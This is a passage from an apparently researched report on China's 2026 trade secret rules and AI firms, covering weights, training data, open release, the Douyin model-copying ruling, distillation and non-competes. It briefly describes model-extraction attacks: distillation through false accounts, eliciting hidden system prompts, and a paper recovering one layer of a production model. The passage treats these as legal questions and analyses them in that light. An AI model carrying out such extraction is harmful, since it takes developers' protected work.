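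At least one penalty appears to date from after 1 June. On 28 August, 北京青年报 described the Beijing decision on AI dubbing software as recent. The regulator in the city's Chaoyang district imposed a fine of 100,000 yuan under Article 26 of the statute, which has governed these fines only since October 2025. It also advised the software's owner to introduce graded access, activity logs and checks on departing staff, much like the measures in Article 9 of the new rules. But 北京青年报 does not mention those rules, and the statute alone would have supported the fine.

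Few decisions under the new rules could be expected so soon, because an owner has to discover the theft and collect evidence before officials can investigate. The difficult Hangzhou case took three years. A simpler one in Zibo took about seven months at most. An employee there had emailed technical drawings to a private account and applied for a patent in his child's name. The owner discovered this in December 2024, and the following July the regulator fined the employee and helped the owner obtain the patent. Yao Lei's description of administrative enforcement as fast fits the Zibo case much better than the Hangzhou one.

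Cohen argues that the lack of data on civil, criminal and administrative enforcement makes it hard to tell whether legal reforms have worked. Based on the available data, he thinks transparency may even have declined during the trade war. Officials have good reason to keep trade secrets out of published decisions, but they could still publish how many complaints they receive and reject, and how long cases take.

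### Why an owner might choose a court or the police

A complaint brings no damages, so an owner that has lost a lot of money has a strong reason to sue. The median award in Zhao's sample of 11 judgments was 50.3 million yuan, more than 17 times the combined fines in SAMR's six typical cases. The sample consists of large disputes that reached the country's highest court, so most owners should expect much less.

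The Supreme People's Court issued a revised interpretation on 17 April 2026, effective 1 May, that gives judges more guidance on punitive damages in intellectual property cases. These are multiplied awards for intentional and serious infringement. According to DLA Piper, the signs of intent now include infringing again after a settlement, and setting up shell companies or changing a corporate structure to avoid liability.

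The interpretation also allows courts to multiply an infringer's operating profit instead of its net profit if infringement is its main business. Suppose such a company has an operating profit of 10 million yuan and a net profit of 7 million. If a court triples the amount, using operating profit raises the award from 21 million to 30 million yuan (about US$4.5 million).

Civil courts can also deal with conduct that trade secret law may not cover. In a Suzhou case described by DLA Piper, two companies had settled a trade secret dispute by agreeing not to hire each other's staff. One then hired more than 20 of the other's departing employees, including department heads and senior engineers. It used contracts with third parties and paid salaries through intermediaries to help them get around their non-compete obligations. The appeal court overturned the dismissal of the claim and awarded 1 million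 yuan (about US$149,000) for unfair competition. The 2026 rules would have helped the plaintiff only if it could identify a specific trade secret.

Suing remains risky even though the statute has shifted part of the burden of proof since 2019. In 2021, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court still called proof a prominent difficulty in civil trade secret cases. It blamed both the nature of the secrets and owners' failure to preserve evidence. *商业秘密合规研究报告* (2022), by the law firm Dacheng, found that most cases ended with the plaintiff withdrawing the claim. The powder maker in Hangzhou had an advantage because officials had already collected evidence.

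The police can do more about an organised theft than a regulator or a civil court can. DLA Piper describes a case in which a department head at a semiconductor company set up a competitor and recruited more than a dozen colleagues. The group took technology for radio-frequency chips, which wireless devices use to send and receive signals. An assessment put the licence fees for that technology at more than 317 million yuan (about US$47 million). A Shanghai court convicted all 14 defendants, sentenced them to up to six years in prison and imposed fines of 200,000 to 3 million yuan.

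## How the rules apply to AI models and their training data

The rules' 31 articles do not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "model". An official who receives a complaint from an AI company therefore has to assess whether each part of its system is secret, valuable and suitably guarded. The answers differ from part to part, so a company can give away one part and still hold another as a trade secret.

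| Part of the system | Where it fits in the rules | What is most likely to defeat a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Data, or the open end of the list in Article 5 | The company has published them or ships them inside a product |
| Architecture | Algorithms | Research papers already describe it |
| Training code | Code and computer programs | The part in dispute is open-source software |
| Training data | Data | A specialist could easily assemble the same collection |
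| Records of experiments | Data, including the failed results in Article 7 | They contain only what specialists already know |

### Weights and architecture

*论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数* (Liao, 2026), a law journal article on the legal protection of model parameters, explains training with a single artificial neuron that computes Y = wX + b. X is the input, and training adjusts the weight w and the bias b until Y is close to the correct answer. A large model contains billions or more of these numbers, which engineers call its weights or parameters. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of neurons and layers, before training begins.

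Article 5 does not name model weights, but its list is open-ended, so a company does not have to fit them into a named category. The simplest argument for including them is that they are technical data, because a weights file consists of numbers that make a technical product work. "Code" fits less well because the file contains no instructions. A company could also argue that weights are part of the algorithm, since changing them changes what the model computes.

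The Shanghai regulator's 2024 guide for AI companies supports this reading by listing "model architecture and parameters" (模型架构和参数) among the technical information that an AI company should consider protecting. The guide is only advice, but SAMR's local office helped write it, so an official in Shanghai would find it hard to reject weights as the wrong kind of information.

According to China IP Law Update, the Supreme People's Court found in a case about impeller data that the data and the software for selecting compressors corresponded uniquely and that nobody could use one without the other. It held that the defendants had infringed both and raised the award to 166 million yuan (about US$24.7 million). Model weights depend on their architecture in much the same way, so a company that has lost both could claim them together as one body of technical information, as well as separately.

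Model weights that stay on the company's own servers should pass the three tests easily. Outsiders cannot look them up, and a competitor who obtained them would save the cost of training. Restricting access and encrypting the file, both of which the Shanghai guide recommends, would be suitable confidentiality measures.

Many companies take someone else's published model and train it further on their own data. The original weights are public, but the adjusted ones are new information made by processing public information, and Article 6 protects such information if specialists cannot easily obtain it. If the Suzhou company had built its defect detector this way, it could claim the adjusted weights as a trade secret. It would first need to check that the original model's licence allowed it to keep them private.

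Architecture is harder to protect because researchers publish so much of it. Under the Shanghai guide, a simple combination of basic data, algorithm frameworks and technical components cannot count as secret. However, a combination of known components can still be secret, as in the Shenzhen case on recommendation algorithms. Chambers quotes the Supreme People's Court's holding in case No. 445 of 2022 that information can be secret as a whole even if it includes some commonly known techniques. The court applied the same reasoning to a New Zealand company's method of purifying a protein. The basic technique was known, but the company had worked out the order of the steps, the reagents and the operating settings through repeated experiments. An unusual arrangement of ordinary layers could qualify on the same grounds if the developer has records of the tests that led to it.

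### Training code, training data and records

The rules list code and data as information that can be a trade secret, so the difficulty is usually proving that a rival used them. The rival trains its models on its own computers and sells only the result, so the owner of the original files cannot see what went into it.

The Supreme People's Court found a way around this in case No. 1503, a dispute over fingertip recognition. The plaintiff could not get the defendant's source code, so the court relied on a test of both products with the same people and the same reading material. Chambers reports that the outputs matched closely, including their mistakes. The court inferred from this that the defendant had used the plaintiff's algorithm and training data.

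Shared mistakes are good evidence of misappropriation, but they can have other causes. Two companies' models may learn the same errors from a public dataset, and a model trained on another model's answers may reproduce that model's errors without anyone having taken a file. A defendant with accurate records can still rebut the inference.

Like the Suzhou company's photographs, text that a company gathers from public websites can qualify as a trade secret only if the company has added something others cannot easily reproduce. An unmodified copy of a public web archive is still public, however large it is. But if a company has tested which mixture of sources trains the best model, the exact proportions of that mixture might be a secret even if every source is well known.

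A company could unknowingly undermine its trade secret claim by publishing a paper that names every source and describes every filter. A specialist may be able to rebuild the dataset from the paper, and the company could then protect only the details it left out. 吴 and 郑 advise companies to review papers, academic exchanges and open-source releases before publication, and to separate the datasets they use to attract users from those they want to keep secret.

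How a company collects data also matters, although the 2026 rules do not directly address it. In a case that the Supreme People's Court publicised in April 2026, a price-comparison company had got past the defences of two linked shopping businesses by imitating ordinary users. It had also intercepted users' cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. 央视新闻's *绕开电商平台风控机制爬取知名电商平台数据 法院判赔500万* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, gives the award as 5 million yuan (about US$744,000), a quarter of what the plaintiffs had claimed. The information taken included product names, pictures and prices. The plaintiffs won on the ground of unfair competition, so they did not need to prove that it was a trade secret.

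Copyright is a further risk. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) warns that loading and storing protected works for training may well infringe the right of reproduction. A developer could therefore have a strong trade secret claim against a rival that copies its dataset and still face copyright claims from the people whose works are in it.

Records of experiments are the easiest part to keep private, because a company has little reason to show them to customers. The Shanghai guide stated in 2024 that data from failed tests might be a trade secret, more than a year before SAMR included failed experiments in its national rules. Article 4 encourages companies to deposit evidence (存证), for example by having a third party record the date and contents of a file.

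### What open release gives up

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. Liao reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 600 million downloads by late 2025, and that other developers had made more than 170,000 models from them.

Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy of the weights and of the architecture users need to run them. The company cannot restore secrecy by removing the file, because others already have copies. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but it works as a contract or a copyright permission, and breaching it does not make the weights secret again. Liao doubts that contracts can control much when so many people use and modify a model.

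Someone who downloads a model's released weights does not receive the training data, the code that produced the model, the logs of failed runs or the weights of the next version. If an engineer took these to a competitor, the company could complain about the theft, just as the Suzhou company could complain about Lin. "Open" therefore describes only what a company has released, which may include the weights but not the data.

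But once a model is published, outsiders can run it millions of times, examine its layers and sometimes recover passages it memorised in training. Article 15 allows people to analyse products obtained through public channels for technical information, so a developer would have little ground for complaint if a researcher learned part of its training method this way.

The law is less clear when a company releases weights to a limited group. In 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and someone leaked the weights within a week. Liao thinks a company would struggle to meet the secrecy test after this kind of release because the group of recipients was not fixed. The Hangzhou ruling on Taobao's data product supports the opposite view, because Taobao kept its secret by restricting access and binding its paying users to confidentiality. A developer that checked each applicant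 and imposed similar terms would have a reasonable argument that its weights were still secret.

Liability after a leak can depend on when someone obtains the file. The person who first posts it breaches a duty of confidence, and someone who obtains an early copy knowing where it came from could infringe under Article 14. Once the file is easy to find on public websites, however, specialists can get it through a public channel, so a later user could argue that it is no longer secret and that using it is not infringement.

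### The Douyin ruling

The best-known Chinese judgment on a model's internals came on 31 March 2025, when the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against Yiruike, which makes the camera app B612. The ruling did not rest on trade secret law. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes the case as probably the first of its kind in China.

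Douyin launched an effect on 15 June 2020 that turned users' photos and videos into manga characters in real time. It had trained the model behind it on artists' drawings paired with images of real people. Seven weeks later, Yiruike launched a similar effect. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, alleging that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters of Douyin's model.

The Chaoyang District court found unfair competition, and the Beijing court upheld its decision on appeal. The Beijing court considered whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model, how similar the two models were and whether Yiruike could prove that it had developed its own independently. The models were nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers (the layers that detect patterns in images). Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences, and the court found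 it highly probable that Yiruike had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model directly.

Both courts relied on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the general clause on honest competition. The appeal court treated the model as a "competitive interest" in which Douyin had invested heavily. It held that Yiruike had violated the business ethics of the AI field by saving itself the cost of training. It did not accept copyright as a basis for protecting the model.

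A trade secret claim would have faced a serious obstacle because Douyin's app ran the model on users' phones, so anyone who installed the app also received the weights. According to Liao, expert opinion in the case suggested that Yiruike might have extracted the model from the app. Liao points out that this looks like reverse engineering of a product obtained through a public channel, which trade secret law permits. That exception is based on the assumption that taking a product apart requires considerable effort, but Liao argues that extracting a model can be easy and largely automatic.

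A contract would not fully solve the problem. The Shanghai guide describes case No. 538 of 2020, in which a maker of gas-permeability testers had required its customers to keep the technology confidential. The court noted that the contracts bound only the customers, who were free to resell the machines to buyers who had not agreed to confidentiality. The guide advises companies to build products that resist reverse engineering. The Suzhou company therefore has good reason to run its defect detector on its own servers, or at least to encrypt the weights before installing the software in a customer's factory.

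The rules leave open whether a buyer may decrypt a file on a phone he owns. Article 15 permits analysis but does not mention breaking encryption. Article 10 forbids obtaining secrets through "electronic intrusion", but it may not apply because the buyer has not intruded into anyone else's system. The statute's new ban on taking data by circumventing technical protections might fit better. However, it covers data that another business lawfully holds, and a court would have to decide whether Douyin still "holds" a file stored on millions of phones.

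Liao notes that the court used the word "parameters" too broadly. The court's list included the number of channels in a layer, the size of its filters and whether the layer used a bias. Engineers choose these settings before training, whereas the model learns its parameters during training. If that is right, much of the comparison concerned architecture, and two companies that started from the same open-source model could have matching settings without either copying the other.

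Liao's three main objections to the ruling are legal. One is that the court did not clearly explain why parameters deserve protection, and so did not properly answer two of Yiruike's defences. The court rejected Yiruike's argument that Douyin's model came from open-source work, citing a lack of evidence. Yiruike also argued that Douyin had trained the model unlawfully, but the court avoided the issue by finding no proven link between the lawfulness of training and the design of the parameters. Chinese scholars disagree about what should happen when such a link exists. Some would protect a model only if its developer trained it lawfully, while others, including Liao, would protect it anyway and let the data's owners bring their own claims. The same disagreement would affect a trade secret claim over an unlawfully gathered dataset.

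Liao also objects that the court relied on the general clause without fully considering whether intellectual property statutes, or more specific articles of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, could protect parameters. Some critics argue that if those laws do not cover parameters, a court should not use the general clause to protect them. Liao disagrees, and sees the lack of coverage as a gap in the legislation rather than a deliberate refusal to protect parameters.

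The remaining objection is that the ruling leaves the boundaries of protection unclear. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and patents expire, but a court that treats any unauthorised use as unethical gives the developer something close to an absolute right. Liao proposes a separate statute that would create a ten-year exclusive right in parameters but let others reverse-engineer models for research, evaluation and safety testing. Legislators have not adopted anything similar, so for now the ruling gives developers useful but unpredictable protection when trade secret law fails.

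### Distillation

In 2026 American AI laboratories accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, stores the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. The second model can acquire many of the first one's abilities without its developer seeing the original parameters. Liao compares copying parameters to copying Einstein's brain, and distillation to learning from Einstein's writings.

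Under Chinese law, the hardest part of such an accusation to prove is often that anyone obtained a secret at all. A public service answers anyone with an account, and an ordinary answer is not secret from the customer who receives it. The model's weights are secret, but distillation does not reveal them. A trade secret claim therefore fails if the distiller got only ordinary answers, even if it opened its accounts under false names.

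The claim would be stronger if the questions extracted something the provider had deliberately hidden, such as its confidential instructions to the model or reasoning that the model produces but the service does not show. The Hangzhou regulator's fine over prompt templates in May 2026 suggests that officials are willing to treat such material as secret.

An attack that recovers the weights themselves also differs from distillation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an attack that recovers one layer of a model, and estimates that using it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo would cost less than US$2,000. Liao overstates the danger by citing this as the cost of recovering the model's complete parameter matrix and contrasting it with a training cost of US$8.51 million. Article 5 can still cover a single layer if it is secret.

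If the distiller did obtain a secret, it might argue under Article 15 that its questions were a way of analyzing a product from a public channel. That argument is doubtful for online services because of the article's wording. Article 2 of SAMR's rules provides that "goods" (商品) include services, but Article 15 refers to obtaining a "product" (产品). A customer who sends questions to a server has obtained only answers, whereas downloading a model clearly counts as obtaining a product. A court could read the exception broadly, since its purpose is to let people learn from what is on the market, but a company could not safely assume that it would.

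The provider might invoke Article 10, which forbids entering servers or application accounts without authorisation or beyond its limits. Most customers are authorised to ask questions. Someone who uses false identities or gets around a ban on users in their country has a much weaker claim to authorisation. A customer who uses a genuine account but trains a model on the answers is a harder case, because the access was permitted and only the later use broke the terms. Article 10 also requires the person to obtain a trade secret, so it does not cover unauthorised access to answers that are not secret.

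Breach of contract is simpler to show. A customer who trains a competing model on the answers is in breach if the terms of service forbid it. But the provider can enforce the terms only against the customer, and a company that buys a collection of answers from a reseller may never have agreed to them. Liao also notes an argument by the American scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley that such terms may be unenforceable because they conflict with the policy of intellectual property law.

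Unfair competition may be the provider's best remaining claim under Chinese law. A provider could argue that a distiller with thousands of false accounts is acting like the price-comparison company in the Ningbo case, which imitated ordinary users on a large scale to get past a platform's controls. The comparison is imperfect because the shopping platforms already held the product data, whereas a model generates an answer only when someone asks, and because the Ningbo court also objected to the invasion of shoppers' privacy. A court that followed the Douyin ruling might still decide that the distiller had unfairly avoided development costs.

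Officials might mistake distillation for copying of the original files. Under Article 20, they may infer infringement from access and substantially the same information, and they might also accept matching mistakes as evidence, as the Supreme People's Court did in the fingertip case. Some commentators suspect that Yiruike had in fact distilled Douyin's model. To defend itself against a finding of theft, a distiller might have to produce records that prove it breached a contract.

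### What developers must tell the Cyberspace Administration

AI companies also have to reveal some information to the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs a filing system under its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms. It applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must file its name, the service's form and field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to publish about the algorithm.

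The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend this filing requirement to public chatbots and similar services with the same potential influence, and also require a security assessment. If regulators inspect a service, its provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. The Suzhou company probably would not have to file anything, because it sells inspection software to factories and does not offer a service to the public.

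The basic filing list does not include weights or source code. However, a self-assessment report or an explanation of labelling rules could contain valuable secrets, and a leak from the regulator could harm the company as much as a leak from an employee.

Article 21 of the 2026 rules would not cover such a leak, because it requires only market regulators and their staff to keep confidential the secrets they learn in an investigation. The Cyberspace Administration's staff are bound by its own rules. Both the 2022 provisions and the 2023 measures require those who carry out assessments and inspections to keep trade secrets confidential. Filing information with the regulator therefore does not make it public, except for the text that the company submits for publication.

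Outside testers may also have a duty of confidentiality under the 2026 rules. Article 12 lets a right holder demand confidentiality from people who learn a secret through inspection or certification. A developer that hires a laboratory to test its model before filing can make that demand in writing, and can complain to SAMR's local office if the laboratory passes on the results.

### Whistleblowers, journalists and researchers

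Article 15's exception for reports to the authorities allows an engineer to show the Cyberspace Administration proof that her employer gave it a false account of the company's training data. The exception does not mention the press, academic researchers or the public.

If she goes to a newspaper instead, she has to rely on the catch-all for other acts that do not infringe, and nothing in the rules indicates that it covers journalism. The newspaper could also be at risk, because Article 14 applies to third parties who disclose a secret when they know that an employee has broken a duty of confidence, and it has no exception for publishers. Article 16 encourages the public to help supervise trade secrets, but only by reporting infringers.

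Much depends on whether the information is a trade secret. The fact that a company lied to a regulator is unlikely to be one, since it gives the company no legitimate advantage over competitors, but the evidence could be. Logs in which a model repeatedly gave dangerous advice are records of failed tests. They might help a competitor avoid the same faults, and Article 7 now recognises that failed results can have commercial value. Article 7 protects the Suzhou company's failed training runs, but it could also help a developer hide evidence of harm.

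Critics of secrecy argue that people cannot challenge a system they cannot examine. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm may want to know what data it used, but the developer can answer that this is confidential. Xiao and Peng find that keeping algorithms secret is partly incompatible with the rules that require companies to disclose how their algorithms work. The Shanghai guide, which is meant to help companies protect their secrets, also acknowledges a conflict between secrecy and algorithmic transparency and calls for a balance.

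Defenders of secrecy can reply that a regulator can examine training data in confidence, without revealing it to competitors. If publication were required, companies might invest less or keep even more to themselves. Most people would also learn very little from published weights, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from a list of numbers. Liao thinks a clear property right could make inspection easier, since the law could then set out when a developer must disclose its parameters and how the state should protect them.

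Confidential inspection can find a dangerous model if the regulator does it well, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials looked carefully or ignored what they found. Outsiders can still test a public service by asking it questions, and they can study published weights in more depth. They depend on the developer or the state for information about a closed model's training data and internal test results.

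## Effects on employees and on innovation

Much of an AI company's knowledge is in its engineers' heads, so trade secret law affects where those engineers can work and what other companies can learn by hiring them. Wang Peng, the Beijing researcher, expects the 2026 rules to encourage investment in research. Stronger protection can do that, but it can also discourage people from changing jobs and slow the spread of knowledge.

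### Why secrecy might help or harm innovation

The Suzhou company spent a year cleaning and labelling its photographs. If a rival could lawfully take the finished dataset, it could sell the same product for less because it would not have paid for that work. A company that expects this may decide not to do the work. The problem is worse for software and data than for machinery, because copying a file costs almost nothing.

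Legal protection can also make companies more willing to share what they know. Without it, the Suzhou company might split its project so that no engineer saw both the code and the data, which would make the system safer but harder to improve. The company would also struggle to sell its knowledge. A customer wants to see a training method before paying for it, but has little reason to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. An enforceable confidentiality agreement partly solves it, because the customer can see the method without gaining the right to use it.

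Critics of strong protection reply that knowledge spreads mainly when people change jobs. An engineer who joins a competitor combines what she has learned with what her new colleagues know, and the result may be better than either company would have produced alone. If she fears a trade secret complaint, she may stay where she is, and her employer then has less reason to raise her pay.

Secrecy also leads companies to repeat each other's mistakes. Patent owners have to publish their inventions, but companies do not have to publish their failed experiments. If five companies each spend 1 million yuan testing a training method that does not work, they could have saved 4 million yuan by having one company test it and share the result.

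California is the usual example of job mobility helping an economy grow. Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) links the rise of Silicon Valley partly to state laws that let employees leave for a competitor. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees was not illegal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if they had taken confidential documents and it was using them. A legal system can therefore protect a company's secrets and still let its engineers leave, if it can distinguish those secrets from the engineers' general skills.

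Article 1 of SAMR's April 2025 draft listed encouraging research and innovation among the rules' purposes. SAMR removed this from the final version and kept only stronger protection of trade secrets and fair competition. The deletion has little legal effect, but the text no longer directly supports Wang's forecast.

### What an engineer may remember

Former employees may use their general knowledge, skills and industry experience, but they still have a duty to keep specific secrets confidential. The rules set no end date for that duty, so it can last as long as the information stays secret.

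This distinction is fairly easy to apply to a customer list or a chemical formula, but much harder to apply to knowledge of what fails, which lawyers sometimes call negative know-how. Suppose Lin had copied nothing, and a colleague at her new company asked her how to improve a model. The learning rate in the table controls how far each training step changes a model's weights.

| What Lin tells her colleague | Likely treatment |
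|---|---|
| High learning rates often make training unstable. | General knowledge, which she may use |
| At her old company, training collapsed whenever engineers combined a certain learning rate with mirrored photographs. | Probably a secret, if specialists do not know it and it saves development time |
| She would not spend time on mirrored photographs. | Unclear |

The last remark contains no numbers or reasons, but the colleague may cancel an experiment because of it. That would count as use under Article 11 if the advice came from the failed training runs. The advice could equally be the professional judgement that Article 15 allows. Lin may not know which it is, because after several years she cannot easily separate the methods she saw fail at work from those she read had failed elsewhere.

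Her old employer would have difficulty proving a breach. The inference in Article 20 depends on comparing the two sides' information, and an experiment the rival never ran leaves almost nothing to compare.

Lin could find it just as hard to clear herself. She might argue that the method's failure is not a secret because everyone in the field knows about it. But companies and researchers seldom publish their failures, so she may not find a paper that supports her.

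Courts have also treated unusually fast progress as suspicious, as in the fingertip recognition case. Chambers describes another judgment, No. 642 of 2023, in which the court scrutinised laboratory notebooks that contained no corrections and recorded success at the first attempt. Versions of the notebooks also contradicted each other and showed signs of backdating.

An experienced engineer will work faster and make fewer mistakes the second time. The court had other evidence in both cases, so neither judgment shows that speed alone proves theft. But a company that hires from a competitor has good reason to record its failed experiments as well as its successful ones, and to note why it skipped others.

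Recruitment interviews raise the same difficulty. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit in which X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Article 13 of the Chinese rules covers implicit as well as explicit encouragement, but only encouragement to breach a duty of confidence, so a general question about experience should still be safe. Asking a candidate exactly which settings failed at her last job would be much riskier.

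### Non-compete agreements

An employer that cannot control what an engineer remembers may use a non-compete agreement, which forbids her to join or start a competing business for a fixed period after she leaves. The employer does not have to show that she has used or disclosed a secret, because taking the job is itself the breach.

Since the Labour Contract Law took effect in 2008, Chinese employers have been able to bind certain staff to non-compete agreements for up to two years after they leave. Freshfields' *Recap* (2026) attributes frequent disputes and inconsistent enforcement to the law's broad wording. The Japan External Trade Organization's guide for Japanese companies, *中国「企業競業避止実施コンプライアンスガイドライン」解読* (2026), finds that Chinese courts tended to favour employers' interests over workers' freedom to choose a job.

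The Supreme People's Court tightened the law on non-compete clauses in its second interpretation on labour disputes. The interpretation took effect on 1 September 2025, according to CMS's *SPC’s Opinion (II) Series 1*. Under Article 13, an employee who never knew or had access to the employer's trade secrets or related confidential matters can ask a court to declare a non-compete clause ineffective. An employee who did know such secrets can challenge restrictions that are broader than those secrets justify.

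China Daily's *Top court interpretation curbs misuse of non-compete clause* (2025) reports that after a livestreamer with expertise in traditional Chinese medicine resigned, his employer demanded 1.75 million yuan (about US$260,000) from him under a non-compete clause. The Chaoyang District court in Beijing dismissed the claim because he had not held a managerial or technical post that would have given him access to secrets.

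On 4 September 2025, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (2025) published more detailed advice in *企业实施竞业限制合规指引* (Compliance Guidelines for the Implementation of Non-Compete Agreements by Enterprises). The guidelines tell companies to try other measures before using non-competes, such as limiting access, encrypting data and moving employees away from secret work before they leave. A company that still wants a non-compete should assess whether it is necessary, and should not impose one on anyone who has not come into contact with its secrets.

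| Issue | What the ministry advises |
|---|---|
| Who can be bound | Senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The company should tell the others in advance why it needs the agreement and which secrets it covers. |
| Length | Two years at most, depending on what the employee knows and how long it will stay secret |
| Area | Where the company does business. A nationwide or worldwide ban needs written reasons. |
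| Monthly compensation | Generally at least 30% of the employee's average wage over the last 12 months, and never below the local minimum wage. If the ban lasts more than a year, generally at least 50%. |
| Penalty for breach | Generally no more than five times the total compensation |
| Unpaid compensation | The employee is free after three months without payment, or after one month if the company ignores a reminder. |

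If Lin earned 40,000 yuan (about US$6,000) a month, a one-year ban should bring her at least 12,000 yuan a month, or 144,000 yuan in total, and a two-year ban at least 20,000 yuan a month, or 480,000 yuan in total. If the company paid only these minimums, the penalty for breaking the agreement should normally not exceed 720,000 yuan for the shorter ban and 2.4 million yuan (about US$357,000) for the longer one. The company could still seek more if it proved a larger loss.

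The law firm HSF Kramer notes in *PRC compliance guidelines for non-compete restraints* that the guidelines are not legally binding. It finds that the 30% minimum is consistent with existing national standards but that the 50% figure is new. In its covering notice, the ministry tells local labour offices to use the guidelines when they advise companies, and to protect both trade secrets and workers' freedom to choose their jobs.

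The guidelines make much the same distinction as Article 15 of the trade secret rules. Under the guidelines, an employee who has only the professional knowledge and skills common in the industry, and has seen only ordinary business information, should not have to sign a non-compete. The guidelines also define a trade secret almost exactly as SAMR does.

The 2026 rules could therefore affect who has to sign. Under Article 7, failed experiments can have commercial value, so a company can more easily argue that a researcher who knows only about its failures still knows trade secrets. SAMR's rules do not bind the arbitrators and judges who hear labour disputes, but they may well find them persuasive. The labour reforms should help livestreamers much more than AI researchers.

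### Disputes over AI staff

The best-known Chinese non-compete dispute over AI concerns Zhou Chang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Tongyi large models. In December 2024, TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba’s large model leader amid dispute* (2024) cited media reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had hired him for an annual package of at least 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million). More than ten colleagues reportedly moved with him. Unnamed sources said that Alibaba had begun arbitration on 13 November over an alleged breach of his non-compete agreement. TechNode gives no outcome, so the reports suggest only that a large AI company was willing to use such an agreement against a senior researcher.

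High pay may also limit the effect of non-competes, because an employer that multiplies a researcher's salary might also cover his penalty for breaking the agreement. Under the labour ministry's guidelines, the old employer can ask for the penalty and also insist that he keep to the agreement. But if arbitration takes a year, much of a short ban will already have passed.

A Guangzhou case about "virtual digital humans", computer-generated characters that talk to users, is much better documented. Rouse's *News & Cases from China* (2026), a monthly summary by an intellectual property consultancy, reports that five senior managers and core developers resigned together in September 2024 and quickly joined a company that had negotiated to buy the technology from their employer but had not reached a deal.

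In November the former employer found that the new company had launched a very similar website. A comparison showed that the source code and database tables were more than 90% similar. The Guangzhou Intellectual Property Court held that the five had obtained the secrets by electronic intrusion and other illegal means, including penetrating the internal network. It also held the new company liable, partly because it had, within a short time, recruited a group of people with confidentiality duties and failed to take reasonable care over what they brought with them.

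The court put the plaintiff's lost profit at 1.65 million yuan and tripled it as punitive damages. It ordered the five employees, their new employer and its subsidiary to jointly pay 4.95 million yuan (about US$737,000), plus legal expenses. That is almost ten times the award in the fingertip recognition case.

Former employees are also the usual defendants in other kinds of large disputes. In nine of the 11 judgments Zhao studied, the defendants included former employees or executives. One of them, a senior designer of machine tools, downloaded 37,340 drawings and technical documents in the month before he left. Four days after resigning, he joined a competitor under a false name. The Supreme People's Court awarded his former employer 381.63 million yuan (about US$57 million).

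In the Guangzhou case and the machine tool case, someone had taken files. An engineer who leaves with only her experience faces a much smaller risk. But published judgments cannot show how many engineers turned down jobs, or employers withdrew offers, because they feared a dispute.

Senior AI staff still changed employers in the months before the rules took effect. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, cites a Chinese report that Guo Daya had moved to ByteDance for pay that could average 100 million yuan (about US$15 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reports that the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models and the head of their post-training both resigned on 4 March, after a coding researcher left in January.

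A company can gain from hiring a competitor's employees. Luo Fuli, a key contributor to DeepSeek's V3 model, left to lead work on Xiaomi's AI models, which have since beaten DeepSeek's on several benchmarks, according to GMT8 Press' *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise*. Her experience may have helped, though Xiaomi also had its own engineers and computing power. GMT8 Press does not suggest that she took any secrets.

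Companies have tried to keep their staff with money as well as legal threats. Semafor's *China’s AI talent war heats up* reports that ByteDance offered its AI team special stock options to stop them leaving. It also cites a Bloomberg warning that the travel limits on AI specialists could make it harder for Chinese companies to keep them.

DeepSeek reportedly attached an anti-poaching condition to its first outside fundraising. Such a condition can limit engineers' job choices without their consent. The labour ministry's guidelines cover agreements between companies and workers, so they would not entitle an engineer to compensation if an investor refused to hire her because it had promised DeepSeek not to.

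### What protection costs a small company

Some of the measures in Article 9 cost a small company very little, such as restricting a folder to the people who need it, keeping the download logs its server already produces, and asking departing staff to confirm in writing that they have deleted their copies. Encryption, regular training and paying someone to check the logs may cost more.

Law firms recommend more than this. DLA Piper advises multinational employers to review everything from checks on new recruits to monitoring after staff leave, and to prepare to respond quickly to suspected breaches. Morgan Lewis recommends a formal exit procedure for departing staff. Neither firm estimates the cost. Their advice reflects what large clients can afford, so it is a poor guide to what a company with 15 employees needs.

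The cost of non-compete agreements is easier to estimate. If the Suzhou company barred five engineers earning Lin's salary from working for competitors for one year after they left, it would owe them at least 720,000 yuan (about US$107,000) in total. A start-up might prefer to spend that money on another engineer. The ministry's guidelines let a company wait until an employee leaves to decide whether it needs the ban, which should save money if only a few employees know its most valuable secrets.

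A small company also bears costs when it hires. A start-up founded by former employees of a large company may have to defend itself against a complaint, and the large company can probably pay for lawyers and technical experts more easily. Rules that protect a small inventor from a powerful competitor can therefore also help an established company delay a new one, even one that has done nothing wrong.

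### What economic research can show

Economists have learned most about these effects from the United States, where states changed their laws at different times. Researchers can compare companies or inventors in a state that changed its law with similar ones elsewhere, which helps separate the effect of the law from changes that affected the whole country.

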